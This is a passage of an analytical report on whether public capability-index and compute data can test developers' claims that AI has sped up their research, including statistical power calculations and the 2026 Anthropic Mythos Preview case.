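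The last column bears on a disagreement between Greenblatt and Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, which would be 40 if the observed gain was 4. Greenblatt, who credits software with two-thirds of progress compared with 56% in the baseline, thinks a labour speedup of about 5.3 would be enough, and reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about 8. Anthropic's figure would fit a labour exponent slightly below 0.3. Greenblatt acknowledges that the figure could also be right on the survey's own scale if the survey recorded a general impression of usefulness and not a labour speedup. But Anthropic has not published the calculation, so outsiders can't tell which it meant.

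All of these predictions assume that research compute stays on trend. A developer whose researchers have become twice as fast has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If it doubles their compute too, software progress doubles. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from research compute.

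### When labour can't replace compute

Greenblatt's formula belongs to a type that economists call Cobb–Douglas, in which enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. A more general formula allows for a limit:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. Below 1, a shortage of either input increasingly limits the gains from the other, and even unlimited labour can raise output only to a ceiling if compute is fixed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, lists these ceilings for several values of ρ. The other columns in the table below apply the same formula to the labour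 speedups given above.

| σ | Software progress, labour speedup of 2 | Labour speedup of 4 | Labour speedup of 12 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 2.31 times | 5.3 times | none |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 2.00 times | 3.5 times | none |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 1.91 times | 3.0 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 1.37 times | 1.78 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.60 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
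| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a labour speedup of 2, σ hardly matters unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal for the larger speedups that developers may soon claim. At σ = 0.5, the residual can at most double. Doubling the growth of the index would require a residual 2.8 times as large, so no amount of AI labour could achieve it without extra compute.

Davidson cites estimates from other parts of the economy that correspond to a σ of roughly 0.45 to 0.87, but argues that labour and compute probably substitute for each other more easily in AI research. For example, researchers with more time can choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

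The one attempt to measure σ at AI companies gives two incompatible answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the output it wants. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, the company should then use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

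ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper over the period and companies used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But researchers need to test ideas at close to full scale, so a unit of compute supports fewer useful experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, faster researchers won't raise the residual unless the developer can also run more large experiments.

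The data are too weak to settle the matter. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second estimate provides little evidence about what happens when a company can run more of them.

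### From eight times the code to a labour speedup

The formulas above need a labour speedup as their input, and nobody has measured one directly at an AI developer. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to derive it from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code as they did before AI agents. Kwa's first model treats a researcher's output as a Cobb–Douglas combination of code and everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results:

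labour speedup = (increase in code)^β

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues considered reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. The labour speedup is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

For an eightfold increase in code, the labour speedup barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code substitutes poorly (σ = 0.5), researchers would respond to faster coding by spending only 17% of their time on it. They would then have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and the labour speedup would be 2.75. If code substitutes very well (σ = 3), they would spend 95% of their time coding and would need to code only 4.2 times as fast, for a labour speedup of 3.07. The speedup is this stable only when the amount of code grows by a factor close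 to e², or about 7.4.

In another model, AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. The labour speedup then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour speedup of 2.5 makes software progress 1.66 times as fast and should make the index rise 1.37 times as fast.

The share of time spent on coding affects the result much more than σ does. The first model gives 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa kept the share at one half for simplicity and said a more thorough analysis should vary it.

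A more serious problem is that the new code may not be equivalent to the old:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. With the central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the labour speedup to between 1.84 and 2.08.
- Cheap code encourages people to build things they barely need. At METR, staff have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check.
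- Researchers may spend more time coding with AI than is useful, because they enjoy it. Kwa's models assume that they divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

Kwa thinks wordier code can explain at most about a factor of two of the increase in code per person. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and within two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, although the newer models did not seem much wordier. Kwa adds that AI probably helps with more than code. A speedup of only 1.3 on everything else would raise the first estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

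Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush found a labour speedup of 2 plausible but objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's first formula would convert that to a labour speedup of 1.6. Rush also questioned which employees the average covers. The difference between 1.6 and 2.5 reflects a disagreement about the quality of code that only Anthropic can inspect, and Kwa agrees that internal data could resolve much of it.

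### Greenblatt's lower estimate

Greenblatt reached a similar figure to Rush's using a different method. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, puts the speedup for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. After the announcement, Greenblatt guessed 1.75 for research engineering and 1.55 for all labour.

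These guesses are low partly because they are for a labour speedup. Greenblatt thinks people might say 3 to 20 times if asked how much longer their current work would take without AI, but much of that work is worth less than the work it replaced. AI-written code is also sloppier, and often nobody fully understands how it fits into the larger system. Greenblatt says this matters less in research, where experiments tend to be small and self-contained.

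Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to software progress, and software is only part of overall progress. A 1.6-fold engineering speedup therefore makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. An analyst who measured the index rising at its old rate, give or take 20%, could not reject Greenblatt's estimate.

There is now some experimental evidence that newer models help more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with a randomly assigned model. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. To get the speedup over no AI, this has to be multiplied by the speedup from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's researchers put at about 2 in February 2026. The product would be 3.6. That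 is probably too high for research in general, because the researchers' figure is a self-estimate and a script's running time is unusually easy for an AI agent to measure and improve.

Kwa and Anthropic disagree less than they appear to. In April, Anthropic said AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's overall progress, because AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgement. Kwa's first estimate, a labour speedup of 2.83, implies software progress 1.77 times as fast, which is also short of a doubling. By the same formula, the pace of software progress would double at a labour speedup of about 3.5.

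### Why a constant speedup fades from view

So far the calculations describe what happens immediately after researchers speed up. Greenblatt explicitly leaves aside diminishing returns, which economists usually represent with an equation from Charles Jones's work on growth. Applied to AI, it becomes:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (research effort)^λ / (software efficiency)^β

This β is different from Kwa's. It measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better, while λ is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. Because efficiency is in the denominator, constant effort produces ever slower growth. Steady growth requires effort to keep increasing, and in the long run:

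growth rate of software efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of research effort

A one-off speedup raises the level of effort but not its long-run growth rate. Progress speeds up at first, but the developer also works through the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls back to its old rate. The developer keeps what it gained in the meantime.

To estimate roughly how quickly this happens, suppose that research compute triples every year, as Kwa assumes, and that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found at OpenAI. With Greenblatt's exponents and λ = 1, research effort grows 2.1-fold a year without AI help. Now suppose that researchers become faster all at once and stay that way.

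| Year after the change | Residual, labour speedup of 2 | Index growth | Residual, labour speedup of 4 | Index growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.29 times baseline | 1.16 times | 1.63 times baseline | 1.35 times |
| Second | 1.12 times | 1.07 times | 1.22 times | 1.12 times |
| Third | 1.05 times | 1.03 times | 1.09 times | 1.05 times |

A labour speedup of 2 raises effort 1.46-fold, which is about what the developer would have added in the next six months anyway. The speedup therefore puts the developer half a year ahead of its old path and keeps it there. By the third year the residual looks almost normal, even though removing the AI tools would slow research considerably. So a flat residual counts against a claim that AI has recently made researchers twice as fast, but it doesn't refute a claim that they have been working at that speed for several years because of AI.

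A speedup that keeps growing has a lasting effect. If the labour speedup doubled every year, the residual in this example would settle at about 1.5 times its baseline value, and index growth at about 1.3 times its baseline. These increases could not last forever if labour and compute are poor substitutes, because extra labour would add less and less to research effort as effort approached its ceiling.

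The residual can also stay flat because AI is offsetting something that would otherwise lower it. Suppose growth in research compute slows from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. Without AI, the residual would gradually fall to about 59% of its old value. A labour speedup that grew 1.8-fold a year would only keep it level, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that AI was contributing nothing.

### The delay before a model's release

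A better training method affects the index only after a developer has used it in a model and someone has tested that model. The developer first tries the method at larger scales, then does the training run, which may take about three months for a frontier model, and then does further training and safety tests. Improvements to the last stages of training can reach a product sooner than a new architecture, which has to wait for the next full run.

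Suppose the total delay is six months, and researchers become twice as fast on 1 January. Models released before July come from research done at the old speed. With the diminishing returns described above, that calendar year's residual is about 1.2 times the baseline, and the index rises about 1.1 times as fast. An analyst looking at the end of the year will see much less than the actual 1.46-fold speedup in research.

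The delay also means that the speedup behind a model's capabilities comes from the AI tools of some months earlier. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview appeared to deliver six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's index in two. Under the baseline, tripling the index's growth through labour alone takes a labour speedup of about 16 times. Anthropic's researchers built Mythos Preview with the help of Opus 4.6 and its predecessors, and even they credited Opus 4.6 with only about a twofold gain. Todd therefore thinks an unusually large training run, or chance, is a more likely explanation.

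Anthropic also argued in its defence that, even if AI had caused the jump, an earlier model would be responsible rather than Mythos Preview, the model under assessment. Greenblatt replied that this should increase concern, because if weaker models had already sped up research that much, Mythos Preview would speed it up more.

### When compute produces the algorithms

The residual test treats training compute and better software as separate sources of progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which the same spending drives both. A model's time horizon depends on effective compute, as usual. Software efficiency follows Jones's equation, but research compute is the only input to research:

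growth of software efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of research compute

Developers tend to increase training compute and research compute together. When they do, total progress is proportional to the growth of compute, and halving that growth halves the growth of time horizons. Any change in the pace of compute growth affects both the adjustment for training compute and the residual.

Suppose a developer on the baseline path raises the growth of both kinds of compute from fourfold to eightfold a year. Training compute then contributes 0.90 OOM instead of 0.60, and once research has adjusted, the residual also rises by half, from 0.78 to 1.17 OOM. Even an analyst who subtracts training compute's contribution correctly might credit AI with the increase in the residual, which came entirely from faster compute growth. The reverse can happen when compute growth slows.

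In this model no labour speedup can raise the residual, because labour plays no part in research. Whitfill and colleagues assumed this partly to keep the model simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out runaway software improvement driven by AI labour. They also sketch a version that includes labour, with estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two-thirds of the weight. In that version, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Compute remains this important partly because it grows much faster than staff numbers. But the sketch counts only human staff, and AI labour could grow far faster.

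The evidence supports the part of the model that describes how training compute affects capability when methods stay the same. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though it levels off somewhat for the largest models. One common slope explains 91% of the variation and implies that software efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from twofold to nearly 40-fold. The evidence does not test whether research compute produces better methods, which is the assumption that would mislead an analyst running the residual test.

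Training compute may also contribute to the residual, through methods that work better at scale. Epoch AI points out that existing models of research effort leave this out and so could greatly overstate how much effort matters. If half of the baseline's 0.78 OOM came from running known methods at larger scale, a labour speedup of 2 would raise only the other half. The residual would rise to 0.96 OOM instead of 1.14, and the index would grow 1.13 times as fast instead of 1.26.

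### Which claims predict a visible rise

The table below applies Greenblatt's formula and the baseline to the main kinds of claim. It assumes that both kinds of compute continue on their earlier trends, and it ignores the delay before release.

| Claim | Residual compared with baseline | Growth of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers merge eight times as much code | No definite prediction; 1.3 to 1.8 times at first if the labour speedup is 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 1.4 times at first |
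| AI has made researchers twice as fast for the past three years or more | About the same | About the same |
| Researchers became twice as fast this year | 1.3 times in the first year | 1.2 times |
| Researchers became four times as fast this year | 1.6 times in the first year | 1.35 times |
| The labour speedup doubles every year | About 1.5 times, lasting | About 1.3 times |
| Software efficiency now improves twice as fast | 2 times | 1.6 times |
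| Overall progress is now twice as fast | 2.8 times | 2 times |

Any of the first three claims could be true without a visible change in the index's trend. A sudden fourfold labour speedup should show up, but only for about a year, so averaging over a longer period could hide it. The claims in the last two rows are the easiest to disprove because they are about results. Even if the developer's agents write a lot of code, these claims are wrong if the index keeps rising at its old rate and growth in training compute has not slowed.

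Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a claim of the last kind, but Cotra reports that the company counts the threshold as met when it either observes or expects to observe progress at twice the earlier rate. The expectation can rest on internal evidence about models still in training, so Anthropic could declare the threshold crossed months before any public score moves.

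## How large a misstatement the data can reveal

In the illustrative baseline, a labour speedup of 2 should at first raise the residual from 0.78 to 1.14 OOM a year, and a speedup of 4 should raise it to 1.67. An analyst can tell these two claims apart only if the error in the measured residual is well below the gap of 0.53 OOM, and one year of public data on one developer is usually not that precise.

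### The error in a fitted trend

An analyst measures a developer's rate of progress by fitting a straight line through its models' scores. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its chance error, is:

SE of slope = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the scatter, or how far a typical model lies from the line, t is each model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date. More models or a longer period make the sum larger and the error smaller.

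Suppose a developer releases six models at equal intervals over a year, and their scores scatter by 2 index points. The release dates lie 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 years either side of the midpoint. The six squared distances add up to 0.70, and the square root is 0.84, so the standard error is 2 / 0.84 = 2.4 points a year. If the index really rises 15.5 points a year, the analyst will usually measure a rise between 11 and 20.

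A scatter of 2 points is realistic. Epoch AI lists scores for six Opus and Fable models that Anthropic released between November 2025 and July 2026, and the scores scatter by about 1.8 points around their own trend. Some of that scatter reflects real differences between the models. Fable 5 scored nearly five points higher than Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days earlier, probably in part because Fable 5 is a larger model. Accurate compute figures would let an analyst remove that part of the scatter.

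The same formula applies to training compute. If the analyst knows each model's compute to within a factor of two (a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM), the standard error of compute growth is 0.3 / 0.84 = 0.36 OOM a year.

### How the errors combine

The residual is index growth divided by b, minus the growth in training compute. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

(SE of residual)² = (SE of index growth / b)² + (SE of compute growth)² + (index growth / b × relative error in b)²

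Leaving out the last term for now, and taking b as 11.2 points per OOM:

| Source of error | Standard error (OOM a year) |
|---|---|
| Scatter in capability scores | 2.4 / 11.2 = 0.21 |
| Errors in compute estimates | 0.36 |
| Both together | √(0.21² + 0.36²) = 0.42 |

If the developer published exact compute figures, only the 0.21 would remain. Without those figures, the analyst would need about 30 models in the year instead of six to reach the same precision.

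The last term can be large. Ho and colleagues measured slopes in three Llama families, and the standard deviation of those slopes is about 25% of their average. An error of that size in b adds 0.35 OOM (25% of 1.38) to the error in the residual, which brings the total to 0.54 OOM.

A test for a speedup is less affected because it uses the same b for both periods it compares. If neither index growth nor compute growth has changed, the rise in the residual is zero whatever b is. The 25% then applies only to the change in index growth. Uncertainty about b therefore has little effect on whether an analyst notices a rise, but it greatly affects the size of the speedup that the rise implies.

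### The smallest rise the test can detect

By convention, an analyst reports a change only if a result that far from zero, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The measured rise must then exceed 1.96 standard errors. A true rise of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, since chance errors push the measurement down as often as up. To pass 80% of the time, the true rise has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

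minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

The 80% is the test's power, the chance that it finds a real change of that size.

| | Public compute estimates | Exact compute figures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (OOM a year) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Minimum detectable rise in the residual | 1.17 OOM | 0.60 OOM |
| Residual compared with baseline | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Labour speedup that would cause it | 5.3 | 2.8 |

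The last row uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress rises with labour to the power 0.55. A 2.5-fold rise in software progress therefore requires a labour speedup of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. With the alternative exponents that Redwood Research mentions, the threshold for public data could be between 3.7 (at 0.7) and 21 (at 0.3). If labour and research compute are poor substitutes, there may be no labour speedup large enough to produce the 2.5-fold rise.

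Even these thresholds are optimistic, because they treat b and the earlier trend as known. If the analyst estimates the earlier trend from six models released over one previous year, with the same errors, the standard error grows by a factor of √2 to 0.59 OOM. The thresholds then rise to about 8 with public data and 3.8 with exact compute figures. Three earlier years of models would remove nearly all of this extra error, but only if progress was steady over those years, and a record that goes back past 2024 includes that year's acceleration.

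### Overstated and understated claims

Suppose a developer says that AI has made its researchers four times as fast, when it has really made them twice as fast. The gap of 0.53 OOM a year is 1.3 standard errors with public compute estimates and 2.5 with exact figures. An analyst testing the claim at the 5% level would reject it only 24% of the time with public estimates and 70% with exact figures.

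Suppose a developer is close to a threshold in its safety policy and reports a labour speedup of 1.5 when the true figure is 4. The reported speedup implies a residual of 0.97 OOM a year, but the true residual is 1.67. This gap of 0.70 OOM is 1.7 standard errors with public data, which gives a 38% chance of detecting the understatement, and 3.3 standard errors with exact compute figures, which gives a 90% chance. Because the developer has the exact figures, it could see strong evidence against its own claim while outsiders see almost nothing unusual.

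| Claimed labour speedup | True labour speedup | Gap in the residual (OOM a year) | Chance of rejecting the claim, public data | Chance with exact compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.36 | 14% | 39% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.53 | 24% | 70% |
| 12 | 4 | 1.38 | 91% | over 99% |
| None | 2 | 0.36 | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.70 | 38% | 90% |
| None | 4 | 0.89 | 57% | 99% |

Overstatement and understatement are equally hard to detect when the gap between the claimed and actual speedup is the same. Large speedups are easier to check than small ones, because an increase from 2x to 4x adds more to the residual than an increase from 1x to 2x.

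The table assumes that the full effect lasts all year. With the diminishing returns described in the previous section, a labour speedup of 4 raises the first year's residual to only 1.63 times the baseline, and a speedup of 2 raises it to only 1.29 times. The gap between the two residuals shrinks to 0.27 OOM, and the chance of rejecting the overstated claim falls to 10% with public data and 24% with exact figures.

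The results also depend on b. If b is 7.2, as in the Llama 3.1 comparison, software progress accounts for most of the index's growth, and the gap between speedups of 4 and 2 is 2.2 standard errors with public data. If b is 19, as in the Llama 2 comparison, there is so little software progress to speed up that the same gap is only 0.4 standard errors.

A claim about overall progress is much easier to test, because the test needs neither compute figures nor b. Suppose a developer says its models are improving twice as fast as before, when the true figure is 1.4 times. If the claim were true, the index would rise 31 points a year, but it rises 21.7. The gap is 3.9 standard errors, so an analyst who knows the earlier trend would reject the claim 97% of the time.

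### More models or a longer window

| Models | Period | SE, public data (OOM a year) | Detectable labour speedup | SE, exact compute (OOM a year) | Detectable labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 0.99 | 16 | 0.51 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 1 year | 0.42 | 5.3 | 0.21 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 1 year | 0.32 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 2 years | 0.16 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 1.6 |

Doubling the number of models in the same year reduces the error by less than a quarter. Extending the window to two years at the original release rate reduces it by more than 60%, because models released further apart in time give a more precise estimate of the slope. But the effect of a one-off speedup fades over those two years, so the longer window improves the test mainly for speedups that keep growing.

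More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI repeated its April 2026 analysis of acceleration with a daily series that fills in the gaps between record-setting models. Its main conclusions did not change.

A single new model is weak evidence about the trend. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, a range that should contain its score nine times out of ten. Epoch calculates it by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. Using data from 1 September 2026, this gives a range of about 164 to 174 for early November. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, which is only at the edge of the range even though it is about six points, or five months of progress, above the trend.

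### Errors that models share

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent across models. But several releases may build on one pretraining run, and an outsider who misjudges that run's compute will get the compute of all of them wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the six models come from two pretraining runs, three from each, and the compute estimates within each group share the same error, so the analyst has only two independent estimates of compute. The standard error of the residual then rises from 0.42 to 0.59 OOM a year, and the detectable labour speedup rises from 5.3 to about 8. If all six models came from one run, the shared error would cancel out.

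Adding more models doesn't reduce an error that grows steadily. If outsiders overestimate compute by an extra 0.2 OOM each year, the measured residual is 0.2 OOM too low, and the standard error doesn't include this bias.

Capability scores share errors too, because neighbouring models take many of the same tests. *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides (Hansen 2012), gives the standard correction for errors that persist from one observation to the next, which adds the products of neighbouring errors to the variance. But an analyst has to estimate those products from the data, and six models are far too few.

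### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

An analyst who sees a bend in a chart and then tests for a change at that date will find false changes too often. Any noisy series appears to bend most at some date, and the usual 5% significance threshold assumes that the analyst chose the date before seeing the data.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured this effect in American output from 1948 to 1987. The usual test compares how well one line and two lines fit the data, and summarises the result as a number called F. The textbook rule treats an F above 3.1 as significant at the 5% level, and by that rule the data had significant breaks at five dates. Christiano then ran the same tests on 1,000 artificial series with no break in them. The correct threshold was 5.5 for a date in the middle of the series chosen in advance, and 10.2 for the date with the largest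 F. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, and the largest F in a series with no break would exceed that more than 40% of the time.

F is based on squared errors, so raising the threshold from 5.5 to 10.2 means a break must be about 1.36 times as large to be detected. If the same factor applied to the six-model example, the smallest labour speedup detectable with public data would rise from 5.3 to about 7. This is only a rough guide, since Christiano had 158 quarters of data and a different kind of series.

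Published thresholds for detecting a break at an unknown date work poorly in small samples. In Hansen's example, a test of American output from 1960 to 2011 gave a p-value of 0.008 by these thresholds, which looks like strong evidence of a break. When Hansen instead calculated the p-value by simulating series with no break, it was 0.106.

The date search also works poorly for recent changes, which are the ones that speedup claims are about. Hansen recommends searching only the middle 70% of the data, because estimates near either end are unreliable. With three years of evenly spaced models, that excludes the last five months. A test by the economist Donald Andrews is designed for changes near the end of the data. It compares how badly the old trend fits the last few observations with how badly it fits every earlier run of the same length. But if a developer has released 18 models and the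 analyst tests the last three, there are only 13 earlier runs to compare them with, and the last three would have to fit worse than all 13 to be significant at the 5% level.

The data can still reveal a large enough change. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 AI models with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their main measure is how much less computing time a model's experiments need to reach the same score. They searched for a break in the trend across the release dates of leading models and found one at GPT-5.2, in December 2025. The measure doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months afterwards. When they ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no break, fewer than one in a thousand gave a result as strong.

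Allowing for uncertainty about the date made the result only slightly less precise. The 95% interval for the later doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date fixed, and 1.7 to 5.0 months when Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the data and searched for the date again each time. The search chose GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the resamples, but it chose a nearby release in most of the others.

Jaffe and Sherburn's other measure compares the model's final result with the expert's, regardless of computing time. The most likely break was on the same date, but a series with no break would appear to have one as strong 12% of the time, so they kept a single trend that doubles every 14.6 months. An analyst could therefore report an acceleration or deny one by choosing which measure to quote.

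An analyst can avoid much of the problem by taking the date from the developer's claim. If the developer says its research sped up when staff started using a particular model, the analyst can add the expected delay before release to that start date and test only the resulting date.

### A trial with simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested whether benchmark data could reveal an acceleration soon after it began. They simulated models whose capabilities rose at a steady rate until a chosen date, and two, four or eight times as fast after it. A typical set-up had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores below 5% or above 95%.

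They then treated the true capabilities as unknown and estimated them from the scores, as they had done with real models. They fitted two connected straight lines to the best models at each date and let the fit choose where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when every model accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

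The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. This may partly explain its speed, since a method that often raises false alarms will also often raise an alarm soon after a real change. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught 80% of them, a 38% false-alarm rate would mean that only about a third of its alarms were correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation, and suggest that better statistical methods could reduce the errors.

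On real data, the method gave a slope ratio of 1.95 for the acceleration of April 2024, just below the threshold of 2, so it did not count under the study's rule. Because the threshold equals the size of the change being sought, chance errors will put the measured ratio below it about half the time even if the rate of progress really doubles.

The delay of two to three months applies to an industry releasing about 60 models a year. For one developer releasing six, the formula for the minimum detectable change gives about seven months of releases to detect a doubling of overall progress in the residual with exact compute figures, and about a year with public estimates. Both results again assume that the analyst knows the earlier trend.

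### What a flat residual rules out

If an analyst with public data measures no rise in the residual, the 95% interval still extends up to 0.82 OOM a year, which corresponds to a labour speedup of 3.7. The result is therefore compatible with researchers working three times as fast. With exact compute figures, the interval extends up to a speedup of 2.2.

Suppose a developer claims a labour speedup of 2 and the measured rise is zero. With public data, this result is barely evidence against the claim, because it is only about 1.5 times as likely if there is no speedup as if the claim is true. With exact compute figures, it is about four times as likely, which is a reason for more doubt but does not refute the claim.

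Smaller speedups are not detectable in practice. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an upper estimate of overall progress being 1.2 times as fast, which would add 3.1 points a year to the index's growth. Even with exact compute figures, detecting that increase reliably would take about ten models over nearly two years, and by then the effect of a one-off speedup on the growth rate would mostly have faded.

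Release delays, diminishing returns and slower growth in research compute can also lower the measured rise, even if the claimed speedup is real. A flat residual therefore doesn't show that a developer overstated its speedup, unless the claim was very large or concerned overall progress.

A large rise is stronger evidence because, if nothing had changed, an analyst with public data would measure a rise of 1.17 OOM or more only about once in 400 tries. The delays and diminishing returns can't explain such a rise either, since they would make it smaller. A developer that says AI has not sped up its research would need to point to something else that changed. Such a cause often exists, as with reasoning models in 2024, and a smaller standard error doesn't rule it out.

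## The test applied to Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is the only developer for which most of the inputs to the residual test exist. It has published scores on AECI, its internal version of the capability index, and in the autumn of 2026 it showed METR its training compute figures. The case began in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview with a system card describing the model's abilities and risks. The AECI scores of Anthropic's earlier models had risen along a straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

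Anthropic measured the bend with two different breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model more than doubles the ratio, because the later slope then depends on the two months between Opus 4.6 (5 February) and Mythos Preview (7 April). The score rose from about 153 to about 161 in that time, but two months is too short to give a reliable yearly rate. Under the illustrative baseline, if a slope ratio of 4.28 lasted and software progress had not sped up, training compute would have to grow about 130,000-fold a year.

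The jump itself required much less. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through the models up to Opus 4.6. At 11.2 points per OOM, that is 0.52 OOM, or 3.3 times the training compute expected from the old trend. Using the values of b from the Llama comparisons gives a multiple between 2 and 6.4.

Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by its human researchers, not to AI. The index can't confirm this, since a discovery raises the residual by the same amount whether humans or AI make it. Outsiders also had no compute figures for the model, so they couldn't tell whether there was any residual.

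Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of data, it took about five times the compute, which at 11.2 points per OOM would add 7.8 points, more than the 5.8-point jump. Price is weak evidence of size because it also reflects what customers will pay, but it was among the best evidence available. Todd's other leading explanation was chance or catching up, because Anthropic had been behind on the index. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the whole jump, which is nearly three times the usual scatter of about 2 points.

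At first, the public index offered no independent check on Anthropic's chart. Outsiders estimated that Mythos Preview was on trend on the index, which seemed to contradict the chart. But a reader of Todd's article pointed out that they had converted Anthropic's own scores to get that estimate.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the error bars. This fits the idea that Mythos Preview did well because it was large. If Anthropic had found much better methods that worked at any size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. The score is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up research, because Opus 4.7 came out too soon to show the effect. It also did not change Anthropic's slope ratios, which use only models that set a new record.

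By autumn, more than one model was above the old line. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. A card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models put it at about 1.7.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

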